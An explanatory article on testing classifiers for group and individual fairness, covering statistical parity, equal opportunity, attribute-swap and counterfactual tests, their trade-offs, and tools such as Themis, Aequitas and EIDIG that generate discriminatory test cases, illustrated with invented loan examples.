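# Testing classifiers for group and individual fairness, and the discrimination such tests miss

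## What a fairness test checks

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank's loan classifier, for example, takes in an application and returns either "approve" or "refuse". Classifiers usually learn their rule from records of past cases, and that rule may treat people differently by race, sex, age or another characteristic on which unequal treatment is a concern. Such a characteristic is called a protected attribute, or a "sensitive attribute" in some papers. Fairness testing means running the classifier on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs to find out whether it treats people differently by a protected attribute, and by how much.

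*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) uses an invented loan program that is simple but can illustrate most of the ideas in the field. Its inputs are the applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and the amount requested, and race takes two values, green and purple. Approval is the favourable outcome. Race and age are protected. Savings is not, but if older applicants have more savings on average, a program that decides on income and savings alone will still lend to a larger share of the old than of the young. Savings is then a proxy for age, an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected one.

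*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, dates the first surge of work on fairness to the late 1960s, when psychometricians (researchers who study educational and mental tests) began to investigate whether school tests were fair. In the 1980s researchers took up the social impact of technology, and from about 2008 they began to study fairness in machine learning and software engineering. Fairness testing as a branch of software testing is newer, with 89% of its publications dating from 2019 or later.

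*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) covers the early part of this history in more detail. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, people began to ask whether entrance and hiring tests discriminated in ways the new law forbade. Between 1966 and 1976, researchers developed several of the formulas that computer scientists rediscovered forty years later. Then the work mostly stopped. By that time there were many competing definitions, and nobody could say when to prefer one over another.

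### Comparing groups

Suppose that 100 green and 100 purple people apply for a loan, and that somebody knows which of them would repay. (A real lender never finds this out about the people it turns away, so the second supposition is a large one.)

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 45 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
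| Would default, and approved | 10 | 6 |
| All approvals | 55 | 36 |

Group fairness is the requirement that some chosen statistic be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. The simplest statistic is the approval rate. Statistical parity, which many papers call demographic parity, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green)

where A is race, Ŷ is the program's decision (1 for approval) and the bar means "given that". The usual measure of the shortfall is the statistical parity difference, one group's rate minus the other's. Here it is 36% − 55%, or −19 percentage points, so purple applicants come off a good deal worse. Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise the same criterion in a 1971 paper by Darlington, who introduced it in terms of correlations and then hardly discussed it.

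An approval rate takes no account of who pays the money back. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages matched. Their remedy was to bring in the actual outcome Y, with 1 for repayment. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group:

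P(Ŷ = 1 | A = purple, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = green, Y = 1)

In the table, 30 of the 40 purple repayers and 45 of the 60 green repayers get the loan. Both rates are 75%, so equal opportunity holds exactly. Equalized odds adds the same equation for Y = 0, so people who would default must also have the same chance of approval in both groups. They don't, because 6 of 60 purple defaulters get a loan (10%), compared with 10 of 40 green defaulters (25%). Nancy Cole proposed the equivalent of equal opportunity in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered the equivalent of equalized odds in 1976.

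So the same 200 decisions violate statistical parity and equalized odds while satisfying equal opportunity. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would not satisfy all three. It would meet equal opportunity and equalized odds, but it would approve 60% of green applicants and 40% of purple ones, a statistical parity difference of −20 points, which is slightly worse than the present one. Hardt and colleagues count this failure as a defect of statistical parity, but someone who thinks the difference in repayment is itself a product of discrimination may well disagree.

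### Comparing individuals

No particular applicant appears in any of these formulas, and a classifier can get the rates right while treating two nearly identical people quite differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built their definition on individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar outcomes. They let the classifier M be partly random, so that each person gets a probability of approval instead of a flat yes or no, and they required for every pair of people x and y that

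D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

The right side is the distance between the two people, from 0 for people who are the same in every way relevant to lending to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. The left side is the distance between their outcomes, which for a yes-or-no decision can be the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of a loan, the other must have between a 70% and a 90% chance. Randomness matters because a sharp cut-off fails the condition. It gives the person just above the line a 100% chance and the person just below it a 0% chance, so their outcomes are as far apart as possible, however alike the two people are.

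The test depends on the distance d, which somebody has to supply. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they imagine a regulator imposing the distance or a civil rights organisation proposing one. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a small hiring example in which one component of the distance is the gap between two candidates' job experience, divided by the largest such gap in the data. By that formula, a candidate with four years' experience is twice as far from one with two years as from one with three, and whoever uses the formula should be ready to defend that.

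Most testers avoid the problem by considering only pairs of people who differ in nothing but a protected attribute. Such a pair is at distance 0, so both people must get the same outcome. In the attribute-swap test, the tester changes the protected attribute in an application, say from purple to green, leaves everything else alone and runs the program again. If the output changes, the application is a discriminatory instance. Galhotra and colleagues call this causal discrimination, because the tester alters one attribute and observes the effect. They score a program by the fraction of all possible inputs for which a swap changes the output. Most of the test-generation techniques in the survey by Chen and colleagues rely on this definition. For programs that return a number, *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser version, |f(a) − f(a′)| ≤ τ, where a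 and a′ are similar inputs and τ is the largest difference the tester will accept.

The attribute-swap test has an obvious hole in it. Take race off the application form and the program passes automatically, since there is nothing left to swap. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a more demanding comparison. On their definition a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with whatever consequences this would have had for the rest of the application:

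P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. X stands for the other features, and Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision after setting the attribute to a′ and letting the effects run through to everything that the attribute causes.

The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations that describe how some variables affect others. Suppose that getting a job depends on qualifications and, where the employer is prejudiced, also on race. The tester first uses a purple applicant's record to infer two unrecorded facts, how qualified the applicant probably is and how likely it is that the employer was prejudiced. The tester then changes the applicant's race to green and recomputes employment from the equations, which may change an unemployed applicant to an employed one. Finally, the tester runs the classifier on the altered application.

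The counterfactual test can disagree with the attribute-swap test in both directions. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone passes the attribute-swap test, because race is not an input. But its prices are counterfactually unfair, since some customers would have bought a different car had they been of another race. If the insurer instead fits a linear model to colour and race together, the race term subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, which leaves aggressiveness, and the prices become counterfactually fair. They then fail the attribute-swap test, because the price for a given car depends on the driver's race. The counterfactual test's weakness is that the tester has to assume a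 causal model, and two testers with different models can reach opposite verdicts on the same program.

### The parts of a test

Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that makes it violate the fairness conditions it should meet. Fairness testing is then any activity that reveals such bugs by running the code, which excludes manual inspection and mathematical proof. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists the usual order of work: engineers state a fairness condition, derive an oracle from it, sample or generate inputs, run the software on them, assess whether the tests were adequate, and repair the bugs they find.

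The result of a fairness test can depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose a tester runs the earlier program, which looks only at income and savings, on randomly generated applications in which every combination of age, income and savings is equally likely. Old and young applicants then get loans at the same rate. If the tester instead draws applications from the bank's actual customers, among whom the old have more savings, the same program shows a gap. Galhotra and colleagues call a score that depends on the population in this way apparent discrimination, and they think it is important to measure. The population that ultimately matters is the operational distribution, the mix of real cases that the deployed classifier receives.

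The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. To test a program that adds numbers, a tester can enter 2 and 2 and check for 4. One input is enough because the right answer is known. But if a loan program refuses a purple applicant with modest savings, the refusal could be sound lending or discrimination, and that output alone doesn't show which. An individual test compares the result with the one for an otherwise identical green applicant, while a group test compares results across a whole set of green and purple applicants.

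Software testers have long checked programs without knowing the right answers, by using relations between outputs. The sine of x must equal the sine of π − x, so a tester who gets two different numbers has found a bug without knowing the correct value. The attribute-swap test works the same way. As Galhotra and colleagues point out, its oracle is the equality of the two outputs, so nobody needs to know whether the applicant deserved the loan. Statistical parity can also be tested without knowing this, but equal opportunity and equalized odds require repayment records.

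Exact equality is too much to expect of rates, so a group oracle also needs a threshold, the largest gap that still passes. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, write the condition as

|P(M(x) = l | x ∈ G) − P(M(x) = l | x ∉ G)| ≤ ξ

where l is the favourable outcome, G the group and ξ the threshold. Nothing in the formula fixes ξ, and Chen and colleagues report that choosing it is hard for any of the statistical measures. One familiar figure comes from the legal literature: under the "80% rule", one group's approval rate should be at least 0.8 times the other's. The purple rate in the table is 0.65 times the green one, so the loan program fails. Dividing and subtracting can give different verdicts, though. Approval rates of 2% and 4% are only two points apart, which a five-point threshold would let through, but their ratio is 0.5.

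A fairness test ends with a report that should help engineers reproduce, locate and fix the fault. An attribute-swap test can supply pairs of applications that an engineer can run again. A group test supplies a number such as −19 points, which may be the more serious finding but gives the engineer much less to debug from.

### Subtle discrimination

Zhang and Wang use "subtle" to describe hidden discrimination against groups that can be identified only by a combination of protected attributes. More broadly, subtle discrimination is any unequal treatment that the usual tests miss, and it takes three forms.

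Discrimination can cancel out in group averages. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a lender approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The statistical parity difference is zero because the approval rates are equal, even though the lender considers savings only for green applicants.

Discrimination can be limited to a subgroup, meaning the people who share the same values of two or more protected attributes. Zhang and Wang describe a lender that approves half of the men and half of the women who apply, but a far smaller share of Hispanic women.

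Discrimination can also work through proxies. In 2016, Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery excluded minority neighbourhoods even though race was not an input, because other inputs, including zip code, correlated with race.

An attribute-swap test would expose the lender with the random 30%, because a wealthy purple applicant it refused would often get the loan if the applicant's color were changed to green. Comparing men with women would not reveal the unfair treatment of the Hispanic women. Bian and You (2025) point out in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that most published fairness measures cover only one protected attribute, usually one with two values. An attribute-swap test on race would have found no problem with the delivery software.

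## Choosing between group and individual fairness as the target

Equal approval rates hide a good deal of discrimination by the lender that picks purple applicants at random and green applicants by their savings, and an attribute-swap test can show how much. Suppose that savings have the same spread in both groups, and that the lottery always returns the same answer for the same application (it might depend on the spelling of the applicant's name). Take 100 pairs of applications that are identical except for race. In 30 pairs the savings are high enough for the green twin to get a loan. The purple twin has a 30% chance whatever the savings, so on average the pairs fall out like this:

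| | Purple twin approved | Purple twin refused |
|---|---|---|
| Green twin approved | 9 | 21 |
| Green twin refused | 21 | 49 |

Each race gets 30 loans, but the twins get different answers in 42 of the 100 pairs, so 42% of all applications are discriminatory instances. The approval rates don't show this because purple applicants are rejected in 21 of those pairs and green applicants in the other 21.

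### How the two scores are related

Galhotra and colleagues give every program two scores. The group score is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. The swap score is the share of all possible inputs for which changing only the person's group changes the decision. They proved that the group score can't exceed the swap score if every possible input counts equally.

1. Sort all possible applications into N pairs of twins that differ only in race. Nothing is left over, because every combination of the other features occurs once for each race.
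2. Let a be the number of pairs in which both twins get the loan, b the number in which only the green twin does, and c the number in which only the purple twin does.
3. The green approval rate is (a + b)/N and the purple rate is (a + c)/N. Subtracting one from the other leaves a group score of |b − c|/N.
4. A swap changes the output in the b + c mixed pairs and in no others. Both members of a mixed pair are discriminatory instances, so the swap score is 2(b + c)/2N, or (b + c)/N.
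5. Neither b nor c can be negative, so |b − c| ≤ b + c.

For an attribute with more than two values, the argument uses families with one member for each value instead of pairs, and compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates. If a family's members from those two groups get different answers, every member of the family is a discriminatory instance, so the inequality still holds. Galhotra and colleagues use the theorem to save work, because a program whose group score is over the limit must also have a swap score over the limit.

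The theorem fails on a real population because twins no longer count equally. For example, a program might approve everyone with high savings and ignore age. If 70 of the bank's 100 older customers and 30 of its 100 younger customers have high savings, the approval rates are 70% and 30%, so the group score is 40 points. The swap score is zero because changing an applicant's age never changes the answer. Each older saver still has a younger twin among the possible applications, but the bank has too few younger savers to pair with the older ones as step 1 requires.

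An experimenter can restore the pairing by assigning the attribute at random. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, describe a 2004 study in which investigators answered US job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly assigned African-American or white-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because random naming made the two sets of résumés equally good on average, the gap between groups was also evidence that employers treated similar candidates differently.

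### The 20 systems of 2017

Galhotra and colleagues ran their testing tool, Themis, on 20 classifiers trained on two public data sets, one of US census records and one of German credit records. Twelve of the classifiers came from earlier research on fair learning. One was a decision tree, which classifies an input by working through a series of questions about it, and it was designed to be fair on gender. Its group score for gender was 0.52%, but its swap score was 11.27%. By the arithmetic of the proof, about 5.9% of the applications would have succeeded only under one gender and about 5.4% only under the other. On race, which the training had not constrained, the tree had a swap score of 38.40%. Apart from logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features, the ordinary classifiers mostly discriminated less than the ones designed for fairness. These systems are old and the percentages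 are of historical interest, but a training method that equalises rates can still leave discrimination in opposite directions that cancels out in the group score.

A few of the published results seem to contradict the theorem. For example, a logistic regression that its designers constrained on race had a group score of 8.90% for gender and a swap score of 7.20%. The theorem applies to exact scores, but Themis estimates them from random samples. It keeps drawing inputs until the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r), falls below a limit that the tester sets, where p is the proportion found so far, r the number of inputs and z a constant for the desired confidence. The largest apparent violation is 1.7 percentage points, which is smaller than the five-point limit, at 99% confidence, used in the paper's efficiency experiments. Subtracting the lowest estimated rate from the highest also tends to exaggerate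 the group score, because random sampling makes even equal rates look different.

### Parity without fairness

Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which statistical parity holds and the outcome is, in their words, "blatantly unfair" to individuals.

The lottery for purple applicants resembles what Dwork and colleagues call the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a lender deliberately approves unqualified members of a group, waits for them to default, and then cites the defaults as a reason to refuse the group in future. A careless lender can do the same damage without intending to. If 40 of 100 purple applicants would repay, a lottery for 30 loans will on average pick 12 people who repay and 18 who default. Dwork and colleagues also mention firms that made sure to interview enough minority candidates, because auditors counted the interviews, but took less care to invite the best ones.

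In another example, an advertiser shows a product to members of a minority who are likely to want it and to an equal share of everyone else, chosen from people who almost certainly don't want it. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but nearly all the useful offers go to the minority.

The remaining example is harder to test for. In a minority culture the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the reverse is true. An employer looking for talent recruits from finance and takes equal shares of both groups, so it selects the minority's less talented students. A group parity test finds nothing because the shares are equal, and an attribute-swap test finds nothing because the employer ignores group membership. To detect the problem, a tester would need a measure that rates the minority's engineering students as similar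 to the majority's finance students.

### The guarantee to each person, and its price

Individual fairness is attractive because it protects particular people. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) describes it as an assurance to each person that she will be treated much like anyone similar to her. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) formalize how this differs from group fairness. A violation of individual fairness can always be proved from a small, finite set of people and decisions, whatever the classifier does to everyone else. For Dwork's definition, two people are enough. A violation of statistical parity can't be proved this way, because adding one more person to the data can change the verdict. Ben-David and colleagues imagine a student whom a university rejects and who then graduates with distinction somewhere else.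 Her degree suggests that the university made a mistake, but a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades would be much better evidence that the university was unfair.

Individual fairness only compares how a classifier treats different people, so a classifier can satisfy it while treating everyone equally badly. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes an admissions program that rejects every applicant. The program satisfies individual fairness, but a capable applicant could reasonably complain. In another of his examples, the creators of a program that scores people's risk of reoffending add the same unjustified amount to everyone's score.

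Dwork and colleagues themselves show how a hostile company could exploit the condition. In their example, 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority. A measure based on credit scores puts 90 minority members and 90 others in a low-credit cluster, far from everyone else. The condition allows the company to treat this cluster differently, so the company replaces the modest loan offer with an insulting message meant to drive its members away. It loses 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Everyone in the cluster got the same message, so comparing similar individuals reveals nothing wrong.

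The more serious objection concerns the distance d, because several critics think that all the moral judgment lies in choosing it. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that agreeing on a distance would itself require solving a hard fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls similarity between people an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. The mathematics doesn't rule out a bad choice, since every classifier passes if d puts every two people at distance 1.

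Fleisher compares two universities. One learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, which does predict success, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores, partly because those students have had less access to test preparation, so it treats a black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can define a distance between applicants under which it satisfies individual fairness. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about which uses of race are fair, and somebody has to make that judgement before choosing a distance to test with.

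*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* proposes to build the distance measure from a fair-minded human judge's answers. Fleisher replies that people share biases they are unaware of, so consulting more judges averages out random errors but not shared biases. He recommends also running group tests, which can detect bias visible only in the aggregate.

The best reason to keep group tests is that they reveal disparities that no single decision can show. Galhotra and colleagues cite an investigation of software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, which found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Each wrong flag, taken alone, is just a bad prediction, and the pattern appears only when someone compares error rates between groups. That comparison doesn't require a definition of which individuals are similar. In *Trade-offs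 Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) say that individual fairness has been less common in applied work because similarity is hard to specify.

### Whether the targets conflict

Individual fairness limits how large the gap between groups can be. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the possible applications, the earthmover distance between the groups is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance d it travels. Dwork and colleagues proved that when no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest statistical parity difference an individually fair classifier can have equals the earthmover distance.

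In the savings example, suppose a high saver and a low saver are 0.5 apart. Making the older group's savings match the younger group's means moving 40% of its members a distance of 0.5, so the limit on the gap in approval rates is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points. A lender reaches this limit by giving high savers an 80% chance of approval and low savers a 30% chance, which produces approval rates of 65% for the older group and 45% for the younger. If the two groups had the same savings, the limit would be zero and individual fairness would guarantee parity. *FairBED* (2026) has a related result for decisions that depend only on a chosen set of inputs. Allowing more inputs strengthens the guarantee to individuals but also allows any disparity in those inputs to affect decisions.

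When the groups differ, closing the gap between their approval rates can mean treating similar people differently. To approve 50 people from each age group, the bank might refuse 20 of the 70 older high savers and approve 20 younger low savers. Younger people with the same savings as the 20 refused savers would then get loans. If the bank must treat equal savers equally, it can equalise the rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, regardless of savings. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a proof that under common conditions the two requirements can both be met only in such trivial cases. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment on census data in which a tool for equalising groups reduced individual fairness more where the groups were further apart.

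Dwork and colleagues propose a compromise they call fair affirmative action. It requires parity between groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement between groups. The method randomly matches each younger applicant to an older one, favoring close matches, so that the younger group as a whole covers the older group evenly. Each younger applicant then gets the decision their match would have received. Some younger low savers are treated like older high savers as a result, but two similar younger applicants still have similar chances.

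Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two do not conflict in principle. On his account, the important question is why the groups differ in the data, and each answer has a corresponding individual measure and group measure.

| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance based on the raw features | Equal calibration |
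| Unjust structures | Distance based on features adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that a score is equally reliable in every group. For example, about 70% of applicants with a predicted 70% chance of repaying do repay, whichever group they belong to. Binns imagines a college that concludes that adversity lowers one group's admissions test scores by 100 points. The college can require equal admission rates or treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. Either way, someone with a higher raw score may lose a place. In his lending example, the bank finds that clerks gave men more time to repay, so a woman's "late" payment is weaker evidence of credit risk than a man's. The familiar conflict between statistical parity and individual fairness is then a conflict between the two rows of the table, and a tester could produce the same conflict within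 one column.

Binns is right in principle, but the conflict remains in practice. Real differences usually have mixed causes, and a college would need good evidence to defend 100 points rather than 50. He concedes that agreeing on the assumptions is empirically and politically difficult. Testing adds another problem, because an attribute-swap test uses the raw distance and treats two people with equal scores and different races as identical. A college that adjusts scores for race will therefore fail the test, however good its reasons.

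### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) gives Griggs v. Duke Power as an example of disparate impact. In that 1971 case, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, when nobody had shown that the requirements were related to job performance.

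An attribute-swap test checks for something like disparate treatment, and a group test for something like disparate impact. Ashktorab and colleagues note that the 80% rule appears in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for workplace discrimination. Neither test matches its legal counterpart exactly. Disparate treatment usually depends on intent, so an employer who deliberately picks a proxy for race can commit it and still pass a swap test. A gap between groups is only the first step in a disparate impact case, because the employer can answer that the requirement is necessary for the job. An engineer who closes the gap by setting a different cut-off for each race makes race an input to the decision, which risks a claim of disparate treatment.

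### Counting individual harm by group

Ben-David and colleagues try to get the benefits of both targets by measuring how individual harm is spread over groups. They start from pairs of similar people who got different decisions. Dwork's definition treats the two people symmetrically, but Ben-David and colleagues count the one with the worse outcome as mistreated. A tester can then compare the share of each group that is mistreated, and keep the pairs as evidence that a particular person could use in a complaint.

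In the example of the 30% lender, an applicant counts as mistreated if they were refused a loan that a twin of the other race would have got. When savings have the same spread in both groups, 21% of each group is mistreated. If only 10% of purple applicants have savings above the green cut-off, approval rates are still 30% for both races, but the rates of mistreatment differ. The mistreated purple applicants are the 70% of those high savers who lose the lottery, or 7% of all purple applicants. Among green applicants, 70% fall below the cut-off, and 30% of those would have won the purple lottery, so 21% are mistreated. Green applicants are therefore mistreated at three times the rate of purple applicants, a difference that the approval rates don't show.

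Such a score still depends on the choice of similarity, and it can reward a bad repair. Ben-David and colleagues consider a set of similar applicants in which one is approved and the rest are refused, so every refused applicant has a grievance. Refusing the approved applicant too removes all the grievances with a single change but leaves nobody better off.

### What practitioners do with the measures

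The choice of measure affects which classifier people deploy. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 24 people with experience of AI to choose among three classifiers that flag toxic comments on a social media platform. Model A had ordinary training, B was trained for individual fairness and C for group fairness. The participants chose first after seeing accuracy figures, then after seeing accuracy on comments that mention particular minorities, then after seeing four sentences in which only a word such as "gay" or "white" changed, and finally after running ten checks of their own.

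| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 89.61% | 88.29% | 88.30% |
| Comments whose label survives a change of identity word | 49.70% | 73.62% | 72.25% |
| Average accuracy gap for minority groups, in points | 6.04 | 4.51 | 4.60 |
| Chosen after accuracy figures | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Chosen after group figures | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Chosen after identity swaps | 29% | 67% | 4% |
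| Chosen after own checks | 38% | 46% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on toxic comments and the accuracy on harmless ones. B and C were almost equally fair by both measures, with B very slightly ahead on each. Half the participants picked C after seeing the group figures, but only one picked it after seeing the identity swaps. Some of this shift may be due to the order, which was the same for everyone, and four sentences are a small sample. Even so, putting only one kind of measure on a team's dashboard probably influences which model it chooses.

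### Matching the target to the decision

*Machine learning fairness notions* recommends statistical parity where the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy or where a regulation imposes a standard. For example, if past hiring appraisals were biased, a fairness measure that treats them as the truth will reproduce their bias. Equal opportunity is easier to defend where outcomes are reliable, as records of loan repayment sometimes are.

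Individual tests suit decisions that someone may have to justify to the person affected, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. They can also be useful when an organisation doesn't know its applicants' groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that individual fairness requires no demographic records, but warns that enforcing it alone could make disparities between groups worse. Testing a program that deliberately corrects for disadvantage requires an adjusted distance or a group measure instead of the plain swap test.

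Running both tests makes sense for most lending and hiring software because together they help locate the fault. If the tests find a group gap but no discriminatory instances, the disparity comes through other features, and the engineer should ask whether those features should affect decisions as much as they do. If the tests find discriminatory instances but no group gap, errors in opposite directions are cancelling out, and the engineer can start by examining the discriminatory pairs.

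## Generating test cases for individual fairness

There are too many possible applications to run an attribute-swap test on all of them. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) count between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10^15 possible inputs for each of the eight public data sets they use, and the data set with the most possible inputs has only 19 features. Most research on individual fairness testing is therefore about how to choose which inputs to test.

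A small invented lender makes the methods easier to compare. It scores income, savings and years at the current address, each on a scale from 0 to 9, and adds a bonus for green applicants:

score = 0.04 + 0.05 × income + 0.04 × savings + 0.01 × years at address + 0.06 if green

An applicant with a score above 0.5 gets the loan. An application is a discriminatory instance if the bonus determines whether the applicant gets the loan. This happens for 120 of the 1,000 combinations of income, savings and address, so the swap score is 12%. Someone testing a real classifier doesn't know this figure and usually has no readable formula for calculating it.

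### Random sampling

Themis, the tool from Galhotra and colleagues, takes the simplest approach. It draws a random value for every feature, runs the attribute-swap test, and repeats until the margin of error for the share of discriminatory instances falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of five percentage points at 99% confidence, testing the invented lender takes about 280 draws. The rule also needs a minimum number of draws, because the estimated share and its calculated margin of error are both zero until the first discriminatory instance is found. Even so, a classifier that discriminates on one input in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing all 280 tests.

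Random sampling is good for estimating how common discriminatory instances are but poor at finding rare ones. Later tools were mostly designed to find more discriminatory instances rather than to estimate how common they are.

### Searching around a known failure

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, which searches in two phases. The global phase samples at random, like Themis, until it finds some discriminatory instances. The local phase makes small changes to each of these and repeats the swap test. This relies on robustness, meaning that most classifiers give similar outputs for similar inputs. The neighbours of a discriminatory instance are therefore probably discriminatory too.

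Suppose the global phase finds a purple applicant with income 4, savings 5 and three years at the address. The applicant scores 0.47 and their green twin scores 0.53. The local phase picks an unprotected feature and adds or subtracts 1. One more year at the address gives scores of 0.48 and 0.54, which is another discriminatory instance. One more point of savings gives 0.51 and 0.57, so both twins get the loan and the attempt fails.

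Aequitas has three versions of this local search. The simplest picks the feature and the direction at random. Another learns which direction has worked, and the most elaborate also learns which features have worked and picks them more often. In tests on six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs Aequitas generated were discriminatory. When Udeshi and colleagues added such inputs to the training data and retrained the classifiers, the share of discriminatory inputs fell by up to 94% for some decision trees.

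Another early tool, Symbolic Generation (SG), finds test cases with a solver rather than by guessing. According to Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, SG first builds a decision tree that imitates the classifier. Each route through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income above 5, savings above 6". SG changes a condition, uses the solver to find an applicant who meets the new list, and tests that applicant on the real classifier. This is symbolic execution, a standard technique for exploring the branches of ordinary programs. SG reaches regions that random draws would rarely hit, but it is slow, and the tree only approximates the classifier.

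### Following the gradient

Twins get different answers only if the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, runs between them. A search can therefore save effort by moving toward the boundary. ADF and its successor EIDIG do this for neural networks by using the gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a small change in each input. Both are white-box tools, meaning they need access to the network's internals.

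In its global phase, EIDIG sorts the invented lender's training records into clusters and takes starting points, or seeds, from each cluster in turn so that they vary. Here the seed is an applicant with income 7, savings 8 and six years at the address. EIDIG runs the swap test, and both twins get the loan. It then computes the gradient for each twin. For each feature where the two gradients have the same sign, it moves the feature one step in the direction that makes the current decision less certain. Increasing any of the three features raises the score, so all three go down.

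| Move | Income | Savings | Years at address | Purple score | Green score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

After three moves, the twins are on opposite sides of the boundary, so the search has found a discriminatory instance. If race had more than two values, the tool would follow the twin whose output differed most from the seed's, since the boundary is most likely to separate those two.

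The local phase, by contrast, looks for changes that don't alter the decisions, so it favours features with small gradients, picking each with a probability proportional to the reciprocal of its gradient. For the lender these reciprocals are 20 for income, 25 for savings and 100 for years at the address, so the search changes the address 69% of the time. That works well here because every value from 1 to 6 years gives a discriminatory instance.

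EIDIG improves on ADF by carrying over half of the previous gradient at each global step, which helps the search through flat or bumpy regions, and by recomputing the gradient only every few local steps. The gradient still gives little guidance where the output is nearly flat, because it is close to zero there. To address this, NeuronFair first finds the neurons most sensitive to bias and computes gradients only for those, according to *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). ExpGA needs no gradients. Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, describes it as combining interpretable models with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters its best candidates.

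Ma and colleagues changed how the seeds are chosen. They flip the protected attribute in all the training records, train a second model on the result, and look for people whom the two models classify differently. These people are more likely to be discriminatory instances, though the swap test still has to confirm it. With these seeds, four existing tools, including Aequitas and EIDIG, generated an average of 3,038 discriminatory instances instead of 1,803.

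### Estimating the gradient from outside

An outside auditor usually can't read a network's gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, keep EIDIG's procedure but estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here f(x) is the output for input x, and h·eᵢ is a change of h in feature i alone. The tool changes one feature slightly and measures how much the score changes. For the lender's seed, raising income from 7 to 8 moves the purple score from 0.77 to 0.82, so with h = 1 the estimate is 0.05. This estimate is exact because the score is a linear function. For a curve like f(x) = x² at x = 2, using h = 0.001 gives an estimate of 4.001, while the true slope is 4.

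A classifier with n features needs n + 1 runs for each estimate. Doing these one at a time would be slow, so MAFT puts all the nudged copies into a table and sends them through the network as one batch. With a nudge of a millionth or less, MAFT did worse than ADF because the change was too small to give a useful slope, and with a nudge of 10, its success rate fell. Wang and colleagues recommend 1, which is also the smallest possible step in data sorted into whole-number categories.

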